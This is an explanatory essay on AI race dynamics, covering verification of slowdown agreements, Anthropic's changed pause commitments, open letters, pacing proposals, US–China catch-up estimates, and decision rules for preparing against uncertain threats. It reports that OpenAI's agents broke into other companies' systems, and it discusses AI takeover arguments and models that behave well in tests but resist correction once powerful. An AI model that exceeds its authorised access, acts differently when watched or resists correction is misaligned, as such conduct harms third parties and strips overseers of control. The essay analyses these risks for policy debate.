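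Gan works out how much checking an agreement between two countries needs. With the payoffs in the table, a country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time, and 1.0 if its rival finds out and the race resumes. A country that keeps the agreement gets 2.5. Cheating stops offering a better expected payoff once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 percent, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5. This is less checking than one might expect, and at that level a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times out of three.

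Inspectors have to find the cheating before the cheating country can overtake the other. If findings arrive at a rate of *M* a month and overtaking takes *w* months, the chance of timely discovery is 1 − exp(−*Mw*), so halving *w* doubles the rate of findings needed to keep the same chance. Inspection also costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than it gains from the agreement. At the cost Gan assumes, the agreement therefore works only if *w* is at least 6.9 months.

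The time a cheating follower would need to reach the leader's frozen position shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding chips. It would need 12 months if it began cheating at the start, 8.6 months if it began after a year, and 5.7 months if it began after two years. The agreement therefore stops being worth keeping after 18.9 months, even though neither country has broken it and the gap between their systems hasn't changed. If inspection costs half as much, the agreement lasts 31.8 months. If it costs twice as much, the agreement never starts.

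Closely matched countries have less time. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so at the assumed cost no agreement between them would work. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and each can check that the other is doing it, keeping the agreement becomes more valuable, and the agreement in the main example lasts until month 25.5.

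Gan chose illustrative values for the payoffs and the cost of inspection, so the dates are not forecasts. The model also assumes that a leader overtaken during the pause has lost for good. But in the same scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader and still finish second after the leader restarted. So cheating is worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is itself valuable, for instance because a country could use it to attack.

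Inspection deters cheating only if the country that discovers it would resume racing. In the table it would, because racing is worth 1.0 and continuing to wait is worth 0.6. But in Gan's scenario the chance of catastrophe in a race is 80 percent, twice the 40 percent assumed in the table. At that risk, the leader would rather let the follower win than join the race, and a follower that knows this can cheat safely. The threat to race would become believable only after about six months of safety research during the pause had made a race survivable enough. A very dangerous race therefore gives both sides more reason to want an agreement, but it can make the agreement harder to enforce.

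Seeing a rival's behaviour quickly usually helps. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that stopping is permanent and that the danger comes only from further development. In its model, firms that observe each other perfectly stop at or before a definite point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then want to stop too. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

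Better monitoring can also backfire. A firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the news before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. Fudenberg and Koh model trust by supposing that each firm thinks its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. If the firms think this likely enough, they race until disaster in every equilibrium. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever.

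Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, which seems to contradict the case for transparency. But the teams in their model choose only once, so a team that learns how close its rival is can use the knowledge only to decide how much risk to take. Firms that can change course later can also use it to hold back when their rivals do.

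## Should AI developers slow down if rivals may not?

The belief that AI was coming anyway helped to bring about OpenAI. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, it is one of many that came out through the court case between the two men.

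Altman thought nobody could prevent AI, but that it mattered who built it first. He didn't ask whether a second well-funded laboratory would make Google move faster. A month later, in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, he proposed delaying a public letter about regulation until the new laboratory had started. He suspected that more people would support the letter once it was published. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

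In 2021 a group that had left OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic on similar reasoning, with other AI companies in Google's place. Amodei (2026) expands on this reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that a careful company at the frontier lowers the risk from everyone's AI because rivals copy its safety methods and compete for staff who care about them. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice.

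There is some evidence that rivals follow a good example. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months after it introduced its own in 2023. But Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. If research lowers a 20 percent risk by a tenth each year, bringing AI forward by a year raises the risk by two percentage points, so Anthropic's example would have to lower it by more than that to reduce the risk overall. Amodei thinks the company's record validates the strategy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also draws others into a race to superintelligence, and that its safety standards are still far too low to justify this.

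### What became of the promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, originally included a promise to pause unilaterally. According to PC Gamer, it said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their abilities outran the company's safety procedures. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Semafor reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

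Anthropic's own explanation is that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, while slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results and ended after stronger models had come out. Anthropic also says that governments had done less than it hoped, and that one company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

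Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. This could happen, but it depends on how close the rivals are. If the company that pauses is well ahead, the others set the pace only after they catch up, and until then the pause delays more advanced systems.

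The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also promises to follow the recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This is close to Parfit's exception, under which firm A would have to stop if B stops. But the promise means little while nobody can tell what the other developers are doing. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments, but that admitting it openly was better than quietly breaking them later.

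### The letter and Amodei's change of mind

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories, and Willison later reported 1,324.

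The letter called for preparations that would make it possible to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown, so people who disagreed about the present danger could sign it. In an early count quoted by Mowshowitz, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, so the letter is good evidence of concern among senior people, but it can't show what most employees think.

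In September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further, calling on the laboratories to agree immediately on a pacing framework among themselves, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

The same month, Amodei published the essay calling for a slower pace. He writes that AI models in 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment (whether they reliably do what people intend) would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show alignment failures, which researchers could learn from if they had more time.

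This explains why a year's slowdown would be more useful now than in 2023, but it might be more useful still in 2028. Amodei doesn't want to wait because AI has begun to speed up its own development, which he dates to roughly the summer of 2026. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He may also dismiss a 2023 slowdown too readily. Even if researchers could have learned little from that year's models, governments and companies could have used the time to build the tools that the July letter says are missing.

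Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

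Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which makes its conduct easier to check but does not oblige it to slow down. By November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei disclosed Anthropic's training delay in the second essay. He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how far AI could speed up its own development.

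Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and developers can build it safely. He writes that if Anthropic ever stopped believing the third reason, it would stop building powerful AI. Outsiders would find it hard to hold him to this, because he doesn't say what evidence would change his mind.

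### OpenAI and the White House

OpenAI cautiously endorsed the July letter. It said that AI development might accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it, and that OpenAI hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. But according to Axios, Altman said the break-in had already forced the company to pause its own model training. So a company may pause without waiting for its rivals when its own systems have just gone wrong.

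On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, "super intelligence" here is just Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

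- Companies monitor what their models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and in use, and make sure they don't hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

None of these layers limits how fast a company may advance. The Accord creates no legal duties, though it acknowledges that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If the companies keep their word, the Accord will provide some of the checking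 that an agreement to slow down would need.

### How the United States could slow down alone

The July letter says the world lacks the tools to slow down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written about a week later, argues that the US government could already make American companies do so with little preparation. The government had in fact just shown that it could hold back a release. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. Controlling development inside a company is harder, and the project offers four options:

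1. The government temporarily bans improvements to frontier models, for instance by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.
2. Companies must use at least, say, 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, most of which they publish. Publication makes it pointless to pass off work on stronger models as safety research, because rivals would get the results free.
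3. Companies may use AI for AI research only if that AI finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
4. Independent assessors estimate each company's risk, and the government sets a maximum.

The project would start with the simplest option and move towards the fourth, choosing either the second or the third on the way. It thinks a well-designed risk limit would be best, because companies could meet it by making their systems safer as well as by slowing down. But the limit would depend on the assessors' judgment, and a government could abuse it to punish a company it disliked. The project also considers a pause relatively simple to enforce, so if a pause is infeasible, as Amodei says, the obstacle is more likely to be political than technical.

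The project illustrates the fourth option with the figures Gan borrowed. A risk limit might reduce the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75 percent in an 18-month race to 40 percent, while keeping the United States ahead of China. The project says that with three companies, this means a risk of roughly 1 percent a month for each company.

If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk per month for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42 percent. But the limit is meant to make the process take longer. If it took 30 months, the total would be about 60 percent, and keeping it to 40 percent would require a limit below 0.6 percent a month. Even the 1 percent limit might be hard to meet, and it is alarmingly high. US aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A risk of 1 percent a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, for something far worse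 than a plane crash.

### Would slowing America also slow China?

The project estimates that American developers are 4 to 8 months ahead of Chinese ones, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the Americans halted. It attributes the difference to Chinese companies training their models on the output of American ones, a technique called distillation, and using methods that Americans discovered. If so, when the rival reaches a capability depends partly on whether the leader keeps advancing.

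Let *L* be the lead in months and *d* the share of China's current progress that would disappear if American progress stopped. China would then catch up in *L*/(1 − *d*) months:

| Share that depends on American progress | 4-month lead | 6-month lead | 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| A quarter | 5.3 months | 8 months | 10.7 months |
| Half | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months |
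| Two thirds | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |

The project's estimate of a year therefore implies that about half of China's progress depends on America's if the lead is 6 months. The share is about a third if the lead is 8 months and about two thirds if it is 4.

Chinese companies very likely depend to some extent on copying American models. According to Willison, Anthropic has urged a crackdown on what it calls "industrial-scale distillation operations", which it would be unlikely to do if copying were useless. But if the Americans stopped, Chinese companies could still copy their existing models. They would lose only the help of later models, which would matter most once they had nearly caught up. So China might reach the American level in less than a year and then find it harder to go beyond it. The project's first two options could even make copying easier, since they direct more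 computing power to customers, unless companies vet those customers carefully.

Chips may also matter more than copying. Chhabra (2025), an Anthropic executive, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor in whether China closed the gap. If he is right, export controls would delay China more than an American slowdown. But a company with few chips has more reason to copy, because copying lets it skip many expensive experiments. The estimate of a year therefore depends partly on chip controls staying in place.

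The project is probably right that slowing the United States would slow China, but planning around a year is optimistic. If *d* is a quarter and the lead is 6 months, the United States would have only 8 months.

Slowing down without stopping would not avoid this limit. Suppose the lead is 6 months and *d* is half. If American developers halt, China catches up in 12 months. If they continue at half speed, China catches up in 24 months, during which American developers make 12 months of progress. Either way, they gain 12 months compared with continuing at full speed. The risk Amodei fears, that authoritarian states will get there first, therefore limits how long any slowdown can last, but it is not a reason to prefer pacing to a pause. The better reason to prefer pacing is that people can keep some of the benefits of progress in the meantime.

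American companies can't yet keep out the best state hackers, so if they race ahead, China might soon steal the systems they build. The project thinks that slowing down while improving security could even leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

### Is it a race at all?

Grace argues that fear of a rival is not enough to make racing sensible. In a 2023 article for *Time*, she compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but if one person runs because someone else might, the ice may break under all of them. Even a runner who expects to run more carefully than the others adds to the danger for everyone, including himself.

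The argument for slowing down is strong if the main danger is losing control of AI, because the winner of the race would suffer too. It is weaker if some developers think the danger is small. They will race anyway, and a developer who slows down may then suffer the same disaster without having gained anything. The argument therefore requires rivals to share this view of the danger, or at least to be open to persuasion.

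Scott Alexander argued in his 2023 *Astral Codex Ten* essay on races that losing a few months would matter little if AI is like electricity or computers, unless it improved itself so quickly that a short lead became overwhelming. Amodei's report that this process is starting makes that exception more plausible than it was in 2023. But very rapid self-improvement would also make AI harder to control, so it strengthens the case for caution as well as the case for being first.

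Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that developers train AI systems without being able to choose or inspect the goals that result. They argue that a system much more intelligent than people, with goals even somewhat different from human ones, would have the reasons and the ability to take control, and that nobody would get a second try. With anything like present methods, they argue, this would happen whether the builder was American or Chinese, careful or careless.

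They propose an international ban. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Anyone who broke the treaty's limits on AI development without permission would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Soares thought the July letter was too soft. He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent, and that a bridge would be closed at once if there were a similar dispute about its risk of collapse.

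If they are right, no country has a reason to race, since the winner would die with everyone else. But their claim that it doesn't matter who the builder is depends on the risk being very high for everyone. Which builder finishes first matters a great deal if a careful one has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 40 percent chance, but it hardly matters if the chances are 95 and 97 percent. The break-in by OpenAI's agents is evidence that present methods fail, but it doesn't show that better methods would. Soares's comparison with a bridge doesn't require near-certainty, since a 10 percent chance of collapse would be enough to close a bridge.

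### The case against slowing down

Opponents of slowing down can point out that even advocates of pacing put the American lead over China at only 4 to 8 months. If AI increasingly does AI research, a country that falls behind may never catch up. American officials might not learn in time that China was about to overtake the United States, and whoever took the lead might be less careful or use AI to strengthen an authoritarian government. Anthropic, in its scenarios for 2028, argues that democracies must lead because whoever leads can shape the rules for AI.

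The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if China came close to catching up. That works only if officials find out in time and companies can restart quickly. Amodei would also try to extend the American lead. According to Mowshowitz, the November essay supports three bills, including one on chip security, and argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small first step towards knowing what the other side is doing.

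The other objection is that people would die because of the delay. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 62 million people die each year. If AI would prevent 1 percent of those deaths, delaying its medical benefits by a year would result in about 620,000 more deaths.

That is a serious harm, but reducing a risk to everyone can outweigh it. If a year's delay lowered the chance of killing all eight billion people by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average, more than the number who die in a year from all causes. Slowing down would also do less harm if doctors and scientists could keep using existing models, as they could under the project's plans. But the 620,000 deaths would outweigh the benefit if the delay reduced the risk by less than about 0.008 percentage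 points.

### What they disagree about

Much of this dispute is about facts:

| Question | Slowing down looks better if | Pressing ahead looks better if |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is AI from a careful developer? | Still very dangerous | Already fairly safe |
| How much would a year of safety research help? | A lot | Very little |
| How much of China's progress depends on America's? | Half or more | Almost none |
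| Would a few months' lead bring lasting power? | No | Yes |
| Can outsiders tell whether a developer has slowed down? | Yes, quickly | No, or too late |

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Amodei mainly about the first question. Amodei says he would stop if they persuaded him that nobody could build AI safely. His disagreement with people who want to press ahead is more about how much a year of research would achieve and how secure the American lead is. Alexander's argument depends on the fourth question, and Grace's depends on the first and on whether rivals see the danger too.

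Embedded evaluators could soon provide evidence about the last question, at least for American companies. Governments could learn something about the third by watching whether Chinese developers fall behind when they lose access to American models. The first is the hardest to answer, because a system that behaves well in tests may behave differently once it is powerful enough to resist correction.

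## When is it rational to prepare before a threat is proven?

People may not settle those questions before powerful AI arrives, and they face the same difficulty with storms, diseases and weapons. They have to decide whether to pay for protection while they still disagree about whether they need it. Suppose a protection costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 30 if the threat is real. The units could be millions or billions of dollars, since only the ratio matters. There are four possible outcomes:

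| | Threat is real | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared | Lose 1 | Lose 1 |
| Not prepared | Lose 30 | Lose nothing |

If the threat has a probability *p* of being real, failing to prepare costs 30*p* on average, while preparing costs 1 whatever happens. Preparing is therefore better if *p* is above 1/30, or about 3.3 percent. The general rule is to prepare if

*p* > *C*/*L*

where *C* is the cost of preparing and *L* is the loss it averts. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, apply the rule to weather forecasts. If precautions cost a tenth of the loss, people should take them whenever the forecast probability is above 10 percent. *L* includes only the damage that the protection would prevent. If a sea wall would stop a third of a $90 million flood, *L* is $30 million.

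People who follow this rule will often prepare for threats that turn out not to be real. If they prepare for ten separate threats, each with a 10 percent chance of being real, about nine will be false alarms, but they will spend 10 and avert an average of 30 in losses.

The rule minimises the average loss, but some people care more about avoiding a ruinous loss. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers a hazard that occurs one day in 30, with precautions that cost a tenth of the loss. With the forecasts he assumes, someone who wants the lowest average loss should accept false alarms on about 8 percent of harmless days, which will leave them ready for just under half of the hazards. Someone who wants to limit the damage in an unusually bad month should accept false alarms on about 23 percent of harmless days, which will leave them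 ready for three quarters of the hazards.

### Waiting for proof

People can usually wait and decide later, but the basic rule compares preparing only with never preparing. In *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, Regnier and Harr propose replacing "protect or don't protect" with "protect or wait". In their model, a property owner in a hurricane's path decides again every six hours, when a new forecast comes out. The owner should prepare now only if *C* is less than *pL* minus the value of waiting.

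Suppose a free study will show in a year whether the threat is real, and a real threat has a 10 percent chance of striking before then. Suppose, for the moment, that the protection works as soon as people pay for it. Preparing now is worth 30*p* − 1. If people wait, a real threat has a 90 percent chance of not having struck yet, and preparing is then worth 29. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 29 × *p*, or 26.1*p*.

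| Probability that the threat is real | Value of preparing now | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.31 |
| 20% | 5 | 5.22 |
| 50% | 14 | 13.05 |
| 90% | 26 | 23.49 |

Waiting and preparing are equally good when the threat has about a 26 percent chance of being real. At 20 percent, waiting is slightly better, because the expected saving from avoiding useless protection is 0.8 and the expected loss from acting too late is 0.58. At 90 percent, preparing is better, because waiting saves 0.1 on average and loses 2.61.

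If a capability is nearly certain to arrive, and to do harm unless people prepare, proof can add very little to what they already believe. Someone who says that nobody can stop the capability, but that it is too early to spend money on protection, therefore needs a reason for waiting other than the lack of proof.

The expected date of a threat could be a reason to wait. In the example, someone who is 90 percent sure of the threat should prepare now if it has more than about a 0.4 percent chance of striking within the year. For someone who is only 20 percent sure, that chance would have to be above 14 percent. Even someone who is certain of the threat can gain from waiting, by keeping the money for longer. At 3 percent interest, postponing a cost of 1 for a year saves 0.03, so waiting is worthwhile if the chance of a strike that year is below about 0.1 percent. People who are sure that a threat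 will come, but not for thirty years, may therefore reasonably put off preparations that can be made quickly.

The example also favors waiting by assuming that preparation costs the same later and that the study will give an answer. Regnier and Harr instead assume that preparing costs more as the time left gets shorter. If hurried protection cost 3 instead of 1, waiting at 20 percent would be worth only 4.86, so preparing now would be better. The study might also be inconclusive, as some of Anthropic's tests were. If people would then prepare anyway, waiting at 20 percent is better only if the study has at least a 73 percent chance of giving an answer.

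### Warning time and preparation time

Most protections take time to build. Waiting for proof fails whenever the warning time is shorter than the preparation time, because the harm begins before the protection is ready. Cryptographers use a version of this rule, Mosca's inequality, to decide when to replace codes that a quantum computer could break. In the two-firm example, people who waited for convincing evidence were exposed for three and a half years.

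The comparison also changes how sure people need to be. Let *h* be the chance that a real threat strikes before a protection begun on proof would be ready, and let *L* include only losses that a start today would still prevent. Preparing now is then better than waiting if

*p* > *C* / (*hL* + (1 − *h*)*C*)

| Chance that a real threat strikes first (*h*) | Probability above which to prepare now |
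|---|---|
| 1% | 78% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 50% | 6.5% |
| 100% | 3.3% |

If proof is certain to come too late, waiting for it is the same as not preparing, and the threshold falls back to *C*/*L*. It therefore makes sense to demand near-certainty only when protection started late would almost certainly still be ready in time.

People can sometimes keep the option of waiting by doing the slow, cheap parts of the work first. In the two-firm example, the defence takes four years to build. Suppose design and testing take three of those years but only a tenth of the money. If people finish those stages early, they need one more year when the six-month warning comes, so they are exposed for six months instead of three and a half years.

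### Harm and money that nobody can get back

In the earlier example of the valley and the dam, keeping options open was a reason not to do something irreversible. With preparation, it can be a reason either to prepare now or to wait. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, explains why for pollution that builds up over time. A society may want to emit less today because it can't undo the damage later. But it may also want to spend less today on pollution-control equipment, because it can't get the money back if the pollution turns out to be fairly harmless.

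In the example of waiting a year, people should prepare now if the threat is more than 26 percent likely. If they could sell an unneeded protection for 0.8, the threshold would fall to about 6 percent. If they could instead repair half the harm from an early strike at no cost, it would rise to about 42 percent. A protection with other uses is therefore worth buying on weaker evidence than one that would be worthless after a false alarm.

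Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, ask whether a society that expects better science should do more to prevent harm now ("act then learn") or less ("learn then act"). The precautionary principle in environmental law suggests it should do more. In their model, people consume a product that may prove toxic, and part of what they consume stays in the environment. They compare two societies that face the same risk, only one of which expects researchers to find out more about it.

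The expected news affects that society in two ways. It will be able to match its later consumption to the true danger, so it expects to be better off and has less reason to hold back now. But its future also becomes more variable, because very bad news would force it to cut back sharply, and that is a reason to hold back early. The second effect is stronger only if people's "prudence" is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence measures how much more people save when their future becomes less certain. If *v* is the utility they get from consumption, the condition is

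−*v*‴/*v*″ > 2 × (−*v*″/*v*′)

Economists often assume that one number, γ, sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Prudence is then (γ + 1) divided by consumption and risk aversion is γ divided by consumption, so the condition holds only if γ is less than 1. Gollier and colleagues cite estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, so nobody can assume that it holds. For other kinds of preferences, the condition is sufficient only for certain kinds of risk.

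In their example with γ at 0.5, the prospect of fairly good information cuts early consumption from 10 to 4, and to below 2 if people also can't remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. With γ at 2 and no such limit, the same prospect raises early consumption. Irreversible harm always favours caution in their model, but they note that the other kind of irreversibility, which Kolstad describes, can make early precaution a mistake.

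This result describes how much the prospect of news should change today's efforts. It doesn't show that early efforts are worthless when γ is above 1. If a threat is 90 percent likely and easy to guard against, people have good reason to act whether or not they expect news.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

The cost-loss rule has no minimum probability. If a protection would avert a loss a billion times its cost, a chance of slightly more than one in a billion justifies it. Anyone who can describe a large enough disaster could therefore demand money to prevent it.

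Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging", and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver. His expected gain is 100 happy days, compared with the one he would give up, so he hands over the wallet.

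One reply is that a promise should become less believable as it gets bigger. Pascal makes this reply himself earlier in the dialogue, when he gives the mugger perhaps a one in a thousand chance of repaying 100 livres but a much smaller chance of repaying 20,000. The reply works only if the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty", which assigns a lower probability to claims that one person can affect an enormous number of others. Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could make people dismiss such a claim even when they had enough evidence to take it seriously.

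In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility. Nobody can tell a chance of one in 10 quadrillion from one a thousand times smaller, yet the mugger's bargain depends on the difference. Another reply is that refusing might also bring a vast reward, perhaps from a different magician who likes caution. Unless there is evidence for one magician over the other, the two possibilities roughly cancel.

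Pascal's mugging can arise without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint of beer and appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future, which any ordinary action has a tiny chance of affecting. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* gives the reply that working to reduce risks to that future is much like voting, which Parfit justified by its small chance of a large benefit. The comparison is fair if the odds rest on evidence. A voter can estimate them from polls and past elections, but Pascal has only the mugger's word.

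These objections apply when the probability is too small to estimate and the case for preparing rests entirely on the size of the loss. They are not good reasons to avoid preparing for a threat that has, say, a 5 percent chance of being real.

US Vice President Dick Cheney made a different mistake. In November 2001, intelligence officials told him that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists shortly before the September 11 attacks. According to the journalist Ron Suskind in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney replied that if there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...".

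A 1 percent chance of a nuclear attack justifies doing something. If the attack would cost $1 trillion, removing that chance is worth up to $10 billion. But a government that treats the attack as certain would pay up to $1 trillion, a hundred times too much, and would accept a hundred times too much harm to other people. *Worst-Case Scenarios*, the London Review of Books' review of a book by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argues that treating small chances as certainties would justify torturing a man on the smallest significant chance that he knew where a bomb was.

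In *Precaution Against Terrorism*, Stern and Wiener point out that the Bush administration made a precautionary case for using force in Afghanistan and Iraq, although the US government had often criticised the precautionary principle on climate change and genetically modified food. After the invasion of Iraq, Saddam Hussein turned out to have had no weapons of mass destruction.

### Competing threats and provoked rivals

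A government that spends as if one unlikely threat were certain has less money for other threats. Sunstein (2007), in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, notes that the Iraq war had already cost the United States more than the country had expected to pay under the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases.

Preparations that each pass the cost-loss test can together exceed the budget. Suppose an agency has 10 to spend. One protection costs 10 and averts an expected loss of 30. Two others cost 5 each and avert 20 each. The agency should buy the two smaller ones, which together avert 40.

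When threats are very large, a precaution that is worthwhile on its own may not be worth adding to another, even without a fixed budget. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) imagine a society facing two disasters that will each halve its future consumption. It can prevent each one by permanently giving up 35 percent of its consumption. Preventing either disaster alone is worth giving up 40 percent, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends preventing both. But the first sacrifice makes the society poorer, which makes a second more painful, and preventing the second disaster would then be worth only 33 percent. The society therefore does best to prevent exactly one. With three disasters, it can be best to prevent the second and third but not the first, even if the society would choose the first when it could prevent only one.

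This matters for sacrifices that are large compared with the whole economy, or for a great many smaller ones. The simple rule is still a good guide for a single modest protection.

Preparation can also increase the danger. At a 20 percent probability, the protection in the earlier example is worth 5 more than doing nothing. Suppose it also alarms a rival, which raises the chance of an attack by 10 percentage points. If the attack would cause a loss of 60, the added risk is an expected loss of 6, and preparing becomes worse than doing nothing by 1. The American missile build-up of the 1960s may have had this effect on the Soviet Union. City Journal's *Worst-Case Scenarios, by Cass R. Sunstein* reports a similar warning from Sunstein that a long war to prevent another September 11 could create more terrorists.

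Unlike a flood wall, some defences can look like part of a plan to attack. A missile shield could protect a country from retaliation after it had struck first. Even a large stock of vaccine might worry a rival that suspects the country holding it of making germ weapons. Governments should therefore ask, before they prepare, how the preparation will look to a rival that doesn't trust them and whether they can let that rival inspect it.

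### When nobody knows the probability

All these calculations need a probability, but for a new threat people may have only a range, or no estimate. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, shows that a range is sometimes enough. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, officials should go ahead without knowing the exact benefit. Similarly, if people know only that a threat is between 10 and 50 percent likely, a protection that costs 1 and averts a loss of 30 is better than no protection. They still can't tell whether to buy it now or wait a year, because the 26 percent threshold for waiting lies inside the range.

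Sunstein argues that it is arbitrary to treat every possibility as equally likely when there is no evidence about the odds, because people without that evidence have no reason to think the odds are equal.

Under the *maximin* rule, people ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the table of four outcomes, people lose at most 1 if they prepare and up to 30 if they don't, so under this rule they should prepare. But by the same rule, they should also give up 29 to avoid a loss of 30, however unlikely the threat is. Sunstein describes the philosopher John Rawls's view that the rule makes sense when nobody can estimate the probabilities, people care little about what they give up, and the other options could end in an outcome they can hardly accept. A precaution that requires little sacrifice and protects against a disaster fits these conditions well. In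 *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) considers maximin a terrible rule for regulation in general.

A less pessimistic rule is *minimax regret*. Manski (2023), in *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty*, defines regret as the gap between what an action achieves and what the best action would have achieved if people had known the truth. The rule chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. If people buy the protection and the threat is false, their regret is 1. If they don't buy it and the threat is real, their regret is 29, because the best action would still have cost 1. So they should prepare. With more expensive protections, the rules disagree:

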